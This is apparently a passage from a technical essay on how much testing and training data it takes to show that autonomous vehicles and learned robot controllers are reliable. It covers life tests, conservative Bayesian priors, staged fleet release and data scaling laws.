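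The estimates of how long a fleet would take are now more out of date than the estimates of how many miles it would need to drive. Google had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles by the end of 2015 and was operating 55 cars, so a fleet of 100 was larger than any known at the time. Operators have since driven many more miles, which makes some of these comparisons possible, but a bigger fleet doesn't reduce the number of miles required.

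### Life tests and extrapolation

Life-critical software that only just meets Butler and Finelli's target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, fails on average once in ten billion hours. In a life test, engineers run *n* copies until they have seen *r* failures, which takes on average

duration = mean time to failure × r / n

One copy would run for about 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would come after about 114 years, but one failure is weak evidence of whether the system meets the target. A one-failure test that rejects only 5% of good systems would accept more than half of the systems that are ten times worse. Waiting for three failures would cut that share to about 1%, but would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

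Testing faster than real time helps with systems that act rarely. If a computer takes a tenth of a second to process a test input but receives only one input a month in service, engineers can run the inputs expected in ten billion hours of service in 16 days. If it receives ten inputs a second, they save no time. Most robot controllers receive inputs frequently because they have to keep correcting a moving arm or vehicle.

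A reactor's emergency shutdown system is closer to the slow case, because it only has to act when something goes wrong. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that 99% confidence in a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure. Engineers ran a test of this kind on the software that shuts down Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

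Some engineers hoped that reliability growth models would let them avoid long tests. Developers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and run it again. They then fit a curve to the improvement in reliability and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs that other researchers had debugged. In one program, A1, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.077% over six recorded stages. On the fitted curve, each further fix divides that probability by about four.

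According to the curve, A1 would meet the ten-hour target, about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, once its developers had removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause only about one failure in 10¹⁴ inputs, so exposing it would take some 340,000 years. For the other five programs, exposing the last relevant bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The model can predict how reliable a program will be after a fix, but developers still have to find the bug before they can fix it.

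These calculations assume, in the growth model's favor, that the curve continues for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data. Butler and Finelli also tried a much easier case, a system that receives one input a minute and that engineers can test a thousand times faster than real time. With a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, exposing A1's last relevant bug would still take 42 years.

### When a fix restarts the count

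Growth models usually assume that every fix works. Littlewood objects that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much harm it might do. For safety-critical software, he thinks the conservative course is to treat the program as new after every fix and count only the failure-free running since the last fix.

This rule is especially demanding for learned controllers. A programmer who fixes a conventional program may change one line and can argue that the rest is unaffected, but retraining a neural network on its failures can also change its behaviour in unrelated situations. *Physical AI* warns that even changing the control rate or the amount of past sensor data used as input alters the system under test.

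Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, raises the same problem with the RAND calculation. Every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate the earlier miles, and so could every change in the roads and traffic. Under a strict reading, a developer would need 275 million failure-free miles between updates. With weekly updates, about 65,000 cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles an hour. That is surely too strict for an update that corrects a street name, but a developer who wants to keep the old miles needs some argument, beyond the miles themselves, that the update did not affect the dangerous failures.

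Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark, for example by comparing cars that drive in easy conditions with averages for human drivers that include hard conditions. Driving more miles would make a company more confident in the comparison without making it less misleading.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini approached the limits of testing from the other side in 1993, by asking what a long run without failures says about the future. Their answer was that a system which has run for some time without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for the same time again. The result assumes that the observer started with no reason to favour one failure rate over another. In general, after t₀ hours without a failure,

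chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So a robot that has worked for a year without injuring anyone has a 50% chance of working through the next year without injuring anyone. To be 95% sure of another year without an injury, its owner would need 19 years without one. For a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, a system would need to have run for ten billion hours without failing, which is also the mean time to failure in Butler and Finelli's example.

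An even chance is probably too pessimistic for many robots that have run for a year without failure. Their makers know something before the test begins, such as how earlier models performed, how fast the arm can move, and how the software was tested. A Bayesian calculation can use this knowledge to shorten the test, but the makers have to show where it came from and defend it.

### What a short test leaves open

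A controller may be safe even if nobody has tested it for three billion hours. Littlewood points to modern airliners, whose service records confirmed the claims their makers made before the first passenger flight. But equally competent engineers built the Ariane 5 rocket that was lost in a disaster in the 1990s. Good service records show that very low failure rates are possible, but a regulator can't tell from them which maker of a new system to believe.

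Other kinds of evidence are still useful. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving *alone* can't establish safety, and they recommended adding simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies. A mathematical proof can also help, where one is available. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion, which would need three billion failure-free samples. If a proof rules out failure for all but a thousandth of the inputs the program will receive, the tester can sample only from that thousandth, where the permitted failure rate is one in a million, and three million failure-free samples are enough. For a robot, the proof would also have to cover the objects and people around it, so few robots are likely to get this benefit in full.

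Evidence of careful development is harder to convert into a number. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but sees no evidence that it is sufficient for failure rates like 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if a company's methods produced very reliable software on average, a particular product could be much less reliable.

Sizewell B shows how assessors can handle such a mixture. Its main protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code and was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. When the station applied for its licence, the assessors had records of the development process, results from intensive tests that were not statistically representative of real demands, and an automated analysis that couldn't handle some of the most complex code. They agreed that this evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands but not one in 10,000. The engineers then re-examined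 the safety case for the whole plant, which also had a much simpler hard-wired backup, and found that one in 1,000 was enough.

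## Can earlier evidence and staged release shorten the test?

The Sizewell B assessors used their judgement to combine test results with everything else they knew about the software. Bayesian inference does this with arithmetic. Before the test, an assessor writes down how probable each possible failure rate is. These probabilities are called the prior, and the test results change them by a fixed rule:

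odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if the robot is good ÷ chance if it is bad)

Suppose a picking robot fails either once in 10,000 trials or once in 1,000, and the assessor considers both rates equally likely. The robot then completes 1,000 trials without a failure. A robot with the lower failure rate would do this 90% of the time and one with the higher rate 37% of the time. The odds in favor of the lower rate move from 1:1 to about 2.5:1, so the assessor is 71% sure that the robot has the lower rate.

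In a Bayesian assessment, "95% confidence" means a 95% probability that this particular robot meets the target. A buyer wants to know this probability, but a failure-free test alone doesn't provide it. Someone must also supply a prior. A full prior states how likely every possible failure rate is before the test, and hardly anyone could defend all of those judgments.

### Assuming the worst prior

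With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this level". Infinitely many priors fit such beliefs, so the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim and reports that confidence.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. In their example, a company aims to build a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, with ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets this goal. The assessor needs to show only that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate is p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile.

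If nobody dies in the test, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% barely above p, because a car that only just misses the claim is the hardest to expose. After *n* miles without a death,

confidence = 0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

The assessor starts with odds of 9:1 and needs 19:1 for 95% confidence, so the odds have to increase by a factor of 2.11. The driving needed for this is ln(2.11)/(p − ε), or 69 million miles, compared with 275 million in the RAND study. The same formula gives the distance for other priors.

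| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Death-free miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Most of the confidence comes from the prior belief, as the last row shows. In the 90% case, the 69 million miles only raise confidence from 90% to 95%. Establishing the prior belief by driving, with 90% confidence, would take about 21 billion death-free miles.

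The saving is easier to achieve when the target is less demanding. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers farm and industrial vehicles that are allowed one failure per 1,000 miles. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the true rate is below one failure per 10,000 miles needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles of testing, compared with about 3,000 under the classical formula.

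### When somebody dies during the test

After one death, the formula would require more miles than the classical bound. In the example, its general form would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million under the classical bound.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a case in which the car has caused 43 deaths and the claim is that its death rate is 20% below the human rate. To support that claim, the classical method requires 5 billion miles, an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a flat prior requires 6.4 billion, and the conservative method requires 79 billion. With 43 deaths in 79 billion miles, the car's observed death rate would be a sixteenth of the claimed rate.

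The reason is that the assessor has to state the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, which the example sets at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. The worst-case prior then assumes that a car that meets its goal has this rate. For such a car, 43 deaths would be almost impossible, so they are overwhelming evidence that the car misses its goal. If the lowest possible rate were one death in 10¹² miles, the requirement would fall to about 45 billion miles.

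Zhao and colleagues defend the large figure on public safety grounds. That is fair after a first death, which should reduce confidence in a car that was supposed to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. For a mature fleet with dozens of recorded deaths, ordinary statistics already give a usable answer, and the conservative answer mostly reflects a guess about how safe a car could possibly be.

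### Where could a prior for a neural network come from?

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed the same verification and finding what share turned out to be free of safety faults after long service. The assessor would lower that share to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it again after failure-free simulation. But few learned controllers have long service records, and nobody can yet prove that a large driving network is correct.

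The researchers therefore place much of their hope in a simple conventional safety system that engineers can verify by established methods, such as one that stops the car. The prior then describes the whole car rather than the network. But Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, point out that a safety monitor's effectiveness depends on the vehicle it monitors, so a developer can't measure it once and reuse the figure. They also caution against expecting too much from careful development, citing early Space Shuttle software that had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

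Zhao and colleagues reject a falling rate of interventions by safety drivers as direct evidence of safety. Drivers sometimes intervene needlessly and sometimes miss a danger, and they may pay less attention as the car improves, so changes in their behavior can lower the rate. Even after a good trend over many updates, the latest one may have made the car worse. A trend model could supply a prior if its "99% sure" predictions had come true about 99% of the time, but researchers have rarely checked models at such high levels of confidence.

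It is hard today to justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold margin for a learned controller without such a safety system. As the table shows, 50% confidence barely shortens the test.

### What a crude log hides

The calculation also needs a detailed record of what happened in operation. A crude log would record a safety monitor's unnecessary interventions and its missed ones alike as failures. In one entry of Salako and Muhammad's made-up log, the car is travelling at 14.8 metres per second, 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second, and the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. Two entries later, the gap is 20.9 metres and the monitor allows a movement it should have stopped.

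Ignoring the type of error makes no difference until the monitor makes an error, but it can then greatly change how many further correct decisions are needed. In Salako and Muhammad's example, an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor errs less than about once in nine billion decisions. The monitor then makes roughly 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, followed by one error. Restoring the earlier 95% confidence takes about 10¹⁰ further correct decisions if the assessor ignores the type of error, and about 10¹³, a thousand times as many, if the assessor takes it into account.

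If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never miss a danger, a single miss may show that this monitor isn't good. No number of later successes would then restore the assessor's confidence in it.

The worst-case prior doesn't prevent this error, because it is the worst case only for the data included in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad offer a remedy for logs that don't record the type of each failure. If a log shows two failures, the assessor calculates the confidence for two needless interventions, for two missed dangers and for one of each, then uses the lowest result. This is conservative, but the lowest result may be zero.

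Better logs require analysis as well as storage. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the recording doesn't show whether the braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, usually by simulation, and the theorems assume that this reconstruction is correct.

According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), failure-free driving eventually lowers confidence in a system if the assessor has any doubt that successive trials are independent. A very long run without failures may simply mean that conditions stayed easy.

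### Carrying evidence across an update

All these results apply to one version of the software, and retraining produces another. IEC 61508 likewise accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They consider this too harsh because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, and the old record is still relevant, if a little less so. It is hard to calculate how much less relevant the record becomes after a change.

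Zhao and colleagues proved a theorem for an assessor who is fairly sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven the 69 million death-free miles from the earlier example, how many more death-free miles the new version must drive depends on how sure the assessor is.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
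| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles enough for a fresh start, because a fresh start would assume 90% confidence that the new version meets the hundredfold goal, while the theorem assumes only that the new version is probably no worse than its predecessor.

The theorem also implies that, beyond a certain point, more safe miles by the old version make the new one *harder* to approve. The worst prior includes a case in which the old version is very reliable and the new one is unreliable. Each safe mile by the old version is further evidence that it is very reliable, which also makes this case more likely.

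*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes the paradox with a stronger assumption. The assessor must be, say, 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old version's true failure rate. Confidence in the new version then grows with the old version's record of safe operation. Without new testing, that confidence can approach 99% but not exceed it.

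This assumption is reasonable when engineers add an independent monitor that can stop a machine in danger. If the monitor works as intended, the new machine fails dangerously only in situations where the old one would have failed too. Retraining doesn't guarantee this. It is more like replacing a system with one built by a process that usually gives better results but may not have done so this time. That supports only the weaker assumption, with its paradox. Regression tests on a library of past situations could justify more confidence, but they can't cover situations that nobody has recorded.

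The latest theorem, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), covers a change of surroundings while the software stays the same. The paper gives the example of a car that has driven through a winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of those it meets in winter and 9% in summer, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

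### Releasing the fleet in stages

Bishop and colleagues propose that, before release, the operator need only show that the fleet will probably get through the next period without a mishap, rather than that its lifetime failure rate is tiny. If the fleet does get through that period, its record justifies a longer period or a larger fleet. They call this "confidence bootstrapping", and the amount of future operation that the evidence covers is the confidence horizon.

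New airliners arguably enter service in the same way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certification requires enough confidence to cover perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. Safe flights in that period then support confidence in the next six months, when more aircraft will be flying.

The calculation starts from the assessor's confidence that the vehicle has no dangerous design fault. In the worst-case prior, the remaining probability is on a failure rate low enough to have caused no mishap so far but high enough to cause one soon. The next table shows how much further the vehicle can operate with 95% confidence that no mishap will occur.

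| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Future operation covered, as a multiple of past operation | Future calendar time covered if the fleet grows steadily, as a multiple of past time |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |

With a multiple of 5, a fleet of constant size that has run for one year without a mishap can run for another five. Under the 50:50 rule of Littlewood and Strigini, it would have needed 19 years without a mishap to run for one more. A growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner. If vehicles join at a constant rate, a multiple of *k* in operation corresponds to a multiple of √(k + 1) − 1 in calendar time.

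In one example, five vehicles run on a restricted site for two years, and then ten more join every month. The horizon drops to ten months and then recovers. If only three vehicles join each month during the first year of production, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. An operator can therefore choose a growth rate that leaves enough time to react.

The method suits a truck in a mine or a crane in a factory, whose safety system may be simple enough for engineers to believe it has no dangerous faults. Nobody can believe this of a car on public roads, so Bishop and colleagues use the method there only as an approximation for about the first million kilometres. A test fleet could grow from one car to three and then nine over three months, with 90% confidence at each stage that no mishap will occur. The software must not change in ways that could make it less safe, and a single mishap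 removes all the confidence.

Strigini (2025) suggests limiting the early risk with a backup claim, a less ambitious bound on the accident rate that the assessor holds with more confidence. If the main claim is wrong, the backup still limits the expected harm.

### Learning on the public

At 95% confidence, the operator accepts a 5% chance of a mishap at each stage. Ten independent risks of this size would give a 40% chance of at least one mishap. But if the assessor was right to be 92% sure that the vehicle has no dangerous fault, the total risk can't exceed 8%, because a faultless vehicle never causes a mishap. This limit doesn't apply to cars on public roads, because even a very good car will eventually kill somebody.

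Over the 69 million miles in the earlier road-car example, human drivers would cause about 0.75 deaths on average. A car a hundred times safer would cause 0.0075, so testing it over that distance would save about 0.74 lives. If the car were instead ten times worse than human drivers, it would kill somebody after nine million miles on average. Human drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance, so if the fleet stopped for good after the first death, the test would cause about 0.9 additional deaths.

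If these were the only two possibilities, the test would save lives on average whenever the assessor was more than about 55% sure that the car was the good one. That is a strong argument for allowing the test, provided that the test miles replace human driving and the operator stops at once. Stage size matters because stopping takes time. In a month, 100,000 of the bad cars driving 1,000 miles each would kill about 11 people, while 1,000 of them would kill 0.1 on average.

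Koopman argues in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that using a clean test record to justify more testing exposes road users to undue risk, and that releasing software updates in phases has the same problem. The numbers partly support this, since the bad car has a 90% chance of driving its first million miles without a death. A first stage without deaths is therefore a poor reason to start a second. Injuries would give an earlier warning. If they rose in the same proportion as deaths, the bad car would injure someone about every 130,000 miles.

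Koopman would base each expansion on the safety case, the documented argument that the car is safe, rather than on miles driven. Bishop and colleagues describe a related approach of Koopman's that counts near misses as well as accidents as evidence. Koopman's position is compatible with their method, which requires the same kind of argument to justify its prior. They disagree with Koopman about how much a few clean miles can add.

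Road tests also raise a problem of consent because pedestrians cannot opt out of them, whereas a factory can train its workers before a robot arrives and keep visitors out. Society already lets learner drivers practise around pedestrians with an instructor in the next seat. But a software fault can put more people at risk than a learner's bad habit, because it is present in every car that runs the software.

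## How much more training data does each cut in the failure rate take?

Testing measures a controller's failure rate but doesn't lower it. To lower it, developers usually collect more examples and train again, and each further example helps less than the one before. In many experiments the failure rate falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data N:

failure rate ≈ k × N^(−a)

The constant k depends on the task, and a is the data exponent. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this curve is a straight line with slope −a, so a larger exponent means the failure rate falls faster as training data is added.

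### The price of a nine

Suppose a team has N₁ examples and wants to know how many it needs, N₂, to cut the failure rate to a tenth. The constant k cancels:

(N₂ / N₁)^(−a) = 1/10, so N₂ / N₁ = 10^(1/a)

To cut its failure rate tenfold, a team must multiply its total training data by this ratio. With a = 0.5 the ratio is 100, so a team that needed 1,000 demonstrations for 90% success would need 100,000 for 99% and 10 million for 99.9%.

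| Data exponent | Data needed to halve the failure rate | Data needed for a nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.72 | 2.6 times | 24 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.35 | 7 times | 720 times |
| 0.19 | 38 times | 180,000 times |

When the exponent a is small, a slight error in measuring it greatly changes the estimate of how much data is needed. Cutting the failure rate tenfold takes 58,000 times as much data if a = 0.21, and 760,000 times as much if a = 0.17.

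### Fitting a peg into a hole

The exponents 0.72 and 0.19 come from the same task at two levels of difficulty. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm push a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance from 10 millimetres down to 4. The robot also had two other tasks, stacking slender blocks and rolling a ball through a target zone.

A scripted program that was given the exact position of every object produced the demonstrations for the peg and the blocks. The learned controller had to copy the program using two cameras and the arm's joint sensors. Xu and colleagues trained more than 100 controllers, typically on 200 to 2,000 demonstrations each, and fitted a power law for each clearance.

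| Clearance | Data exponent | Price of a nine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 24 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 53 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 110 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 720 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 180,000 times |

Stacking was harder to learn. Its exponent fell from 0.26 for the widest blocks to 0.06 for the narrowest.

The fits also give the number of demonstrations needed for any success rate. Xu and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithms, but their fitted numbers are consistent with each other only in base 2, so the results below use that base.

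| Success rate | Loose peg (10 mm) | Tight peg (4 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 5,300 |
| 90% | 3,300 | 25 million |
| 99% | 80,000 | 5 × 10¹² |
| 99.9% | 2 million | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 99.99% | 48 million | 2 × 10²³ |

Of the demonstration counts in the table, only the 350 lies within the range of the experiments. On the fitted lines, going from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations raises success from about 25% to 86% for the loose peg and from about 7% to 40% for the tight one. The last rows for the tight peg are too extreme to be credible forecasts, but they show that recording more of the same demonstrations will not make this robot reliable.

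The measurements are also rougher than the close fits suggest. Each point comes from a single training run, because a run took about 20 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Each run's score is the average of its three best results during training, which somewhat overstates the controller's performance. All the measurements were made in simulation.

### A second law, for precision

Xu and colleagues also asked how much data a fixed success rate takes as the job becomes more exacting. Their formula is

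log N = m / (P − c) + n

where P is the clearance and m and n are fitted constants. The constant c is a limit on precision. As the clearance approaches c, the data requirement grows without bound, and a clearance below c is out of reach for that robot however much data it gets. For the peg task c is 2.35 millimetres. At 90% success the formula gives about 2,300 demonstrations for a 10-millimetre clearance, 12,000 for 7 millimetres, 310,000 for 5 and 29 million for 4.

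The formula's almost perfect fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because it partly reflects agreement between two formulas. Xu and colleagues estimated how much data 90% success would take by extending the lines from their first law well beyond the largest training sets.

Their comparisons between different versions of the robot are more useful, because an engineer can act on them.

| Version of the peg task | Limit c |
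|---|---|
| Standard | 2.35 mm |
| No camera on the wrist | 3.85 mm |
| More direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Only the objects' positions vary | 1.00 mm |

Xu and colleagues got a more precise learned controller by training it on demonstrations from a less reliable script. The standard script paused at the hole and made two small corrections before pushing, and it succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres. The more aggressive script pushed straight in and succeeded only about half the time, and they discarded its failures before training. Their explanation is that the standard script did different things in situations that looked alike to the cameras, so the learner couldn't tell when to correct and when to push.

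The network must also be large enough to benefit from more data. In the ball task, a small network showed no clear improvement with more demonstrations, while a larger one followed the power law closely. All these results are for plain imitation. Practice on the robot, pretraining or synthetic data may change the curve.

### How a long tail produces a power law

A simple model explains why learning might slow down in this way. A robot meets many kinds of situation, and it handles a kind correctly once its training data include one example of it. The kinds are ranked from the commonest to the rarest, and their frequency falls as rank to the power −α, where α is greater than 1. A kind with frequency p is missing from N random examples with probability (1 − p)^N, so

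failure rate = Σ pₖ (1 − pₖ)^N

where the sum runs over all kinds k. Kinds much more common than one in N are almost certainly in the data, and much rarer kinds almost certainly aren't. The boundary between them lies at a rank proportional to N^(1/α). All the kinds beyond rank r together have a frequency proportional to r^(−(α − 1)). Putting the boundary rank into this expression gives

failure rate ∝ N^(−(1 − 1/α))

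so the data exponent is 1 − 1/α. With α = 2 it is one half, and a nine costs 100 times the data. In that case the robot fails about 6.9% of the time after 100 examples, 0.69% after 10,000 and 0.069% after a million. A heavier tail, with α = 1.5, raises the price of a nine to 1,000 times, and a lighter one, with α = 3, lowers it to 32 times.

*Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives this exponent for machine learning, and *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) proves it in a general model of how people and machines gain experience. According to Novikov, researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had independently reached the same formula. In the debugging record that Littlewood and Strigini followed, cutting the failure rate tenfold would have taken about eighty times the running time, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.53.

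The result is very different for a closed set of K equally common situations. The unseen share is then

(1 − 1/K)^N ≈ e^(−N/K)

and each nine takes about 2.3 × K further examples. A robot with 100 such situations needs about 230 examples for 90% success, 460 for 99% and 690 for 99.9%. The team adds the same amount of data for each nine and doesn't have to multiply what it has.

A real factory cell probably lies between these cases, because it has a limited number of situations and some are more common than others. Its failure rate would roughly follow a power law until the training data covered most of the rarest situations, and would then fall faster. *Learning Curve Theory* reports one experiment of this kind, in which the error eventually drops below the fitted power law. A factory owner therefore has a reason to limit the number of situations by standardising parts, lighting and fixtures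 before paying for more demonstrations.

The model leaves out generalisation. A robot that has learned to pick up a red cup may manage a blue one at the first attempt, so it may need less data than the formula implies. The basic model also assumes that the robot never forgets. Novikov's version includes forgetting, which limits the success rate. If a learner masters new situations a hundred times as readily as it loses old ones, its success rate levels off at about 99%.

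Novikov shows that several mechanisms besides a long tail produce power-law curves, so a power law in the results doesn't prove that a long tail caused it. For instance, Xu and colleagues' simulator had no strange objects or unusual accidents, yet the exponents measured in it were sometimes tiny. The difficulty there probably came from the accuracy required and the number of ways the scene could vary.

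### More places or more repetitions?

In the long-tail model, a second example of the same situation teaches the controller nothing, so a team should collect varied examples. Lin, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots. People used hand-held grippers to record themselves pouring water and positioning a computer mouse in 32 places. The researchers then trained controllers on different numbers of places, objects and demonstrations, and tested them in places or with objects that were not in their training data.

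Performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of training places and objects, while more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Cutting the demonstrations to an eighth made the pouring robot much worse when it trained with 8 bottles, but made almost no difference when it trained with 32. By favoring a variety of places and objects over repeated demonstrations, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for about 90% success at folding towels and unplugging chargers in new places.

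Raising the score from 0.9 to 0.99 appeared to need much more data. On the fitted curve, a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs of a place and an object in total, 37 times as many as the researchers had. The score gives partial credit for each step, so 0.99 doesn't mean 99% success. Most controllers were also tested in only 40 trials, too few to show even 95% success.

Later work mostly supports the preference for variety. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which proposes a way for robots to accumulate skills, reviews the large imitation studies and concludes that variety is often more useful than repeatedly sampling one condition. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), a comparison of imitation methods, found that success on single tasks often did not rise steadily with more demonstrations and sometimes fell, possibly because people perform the same task in different ways and so give the controller inconsistent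 examples.

Repeated demonstrations can still help a great deal when the task is hard and the setting is fixed. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), a simulated robot hand working at normal speed succeeded in 27% of trials after 50 demonstrations, 44% after 100 and all 100 trials after 297. A power law fitted to the first two results would give a failure rate of about 37% at 297 demonstrations. Having only a fixed set of situations to learn could explain the faster improvement, though 100 successes in 100 trials are still consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

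*SuperSuit* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison on a real robot that had to lift, carry and stack a crate.

| Demonstrations by remote control | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 |
| 110 | 8 |
| 210 | 12 |
| 410 | 15 |

The last 300 demonstrations cut the failure rate from 60% to 25%, a power-law exponent of about 0.67. If that trend continued, 99% success would take about 52,000 demonstrations. One operator working at the team's pace of 13 an hour would need around 3,900 hours to collect them, or two years of full-time work. This estimate is very rough because 15 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 53% to 89%.

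### What more driving data buys

Driving companies can collect far more data than robot laboratories because their cars record it while people drive. Their researchers measure progress with open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the path the controller proposes with the path a human driver took. A closed-loop test lets the controller drive, usually in a simulator, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

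Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple camera-based controller at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. Its open-loop error, the distance between the proposed and actual positions after three seconds, kept falling as the training data grew. But the researchers estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000.

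These figures rise so steeply because the fitted curve is a power law plus a constant:

error = floor + k × N^(−a)

At 8,192 hours the floor already made up about 93% of the error, so according to the fit, more data could have reduced this controller's error by at most about 7%. The road didn't set that floor, however, since a larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, or 63% less data.

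In the closed-loop test, more training data stopped helping after 256 hours. On two simulated motorway routes with little traffic, the average distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area levelled off at about one kilometre. Naumann and colleagues partly blame compounding errors, since recordings of good drivers contain few examples of a car recovering from the edge of its lane. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar pattern with 30,000 hours of data, finding a power law in open-loop tests but not in closed-loop ones.

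Waymo's results were more encouraging. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. As data, network size and computing power increased together, closed-loop failures in simulation fell as a power law in computing power plus a constant. The fits suggest that a team with ten times the computing power should use about 2.8 times the data and a network 4.3 times as large.

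Waymo's controller received a processed description of the road and its users, while NVIDIA's worked from camera images, which may explain part of the difference. Waymo also counted failures differently. A 30-second scenario failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the curve doesn't show how fast collisions alone fell. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their experiments cover too narrow a range of computing power to establish a law for closed-loop driving.

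*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) plots collisions separately, for simulated cars that learned by imitation. Power laws fit the data well for most types of manoeuvre. Reversing was too rare for a stable estimate. The simulation recorded no reversing collisions once the training set exceeded 5,000 scenes, but with so few cases, that is weak evidence that the cars reversed safely.

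Ordinary driving data are mostly uneventful. In the NVIDIA set, 92% of the examples showed a car keeping its lane, 5% a turn and 3% a lane change. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is why their best networks needed so much data for their size. They also report that Zheng and colleagues improved performance significantly by adding more rare scenarios.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy describes a "march of nines" in which every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. This seems to contradict a law under which every nine takes 100 times as much data. Karpathy told Patel that a Waymo prototype gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. In his view, a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and there are still "different pockets of behavior that need patching".

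Both accounts can be true if data become cheaper as fast as the need for them grows. If the exponent is 0.5, a company whose total data grow tenfold every year, because it sells more cars and automates the labelling, would gain a nine every two years with the same staff. That makes two and a half nines in five years, which happens to match Karpathy's guess for his time at Tesla. A robotics start-up that pays people by the hour to record demonstrations would have a much harder time, because the cost of each hour stays about the same as it collects more.

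Targeted collection also reduces the amount of data needed. Engineers who know where the controller fails can collect examples of exactly those situations instead of more miles of straight road. In the long-tail model with α = 2, perfect targeting reduces the examples needed for a tenfold cut in the failure rate from 100 times as many to 10 times as many. It can't reduce them further because the engineers still have to cover ten times as many kinds of situation. The work for each further tenfold cut would stay constant only if each new kind took a tenth as much effort as the earlier ones, which might happen if one fix covered many related cases. Engineers also have to find the rare situations first, which requires a large fleet or a good way of searching for them.

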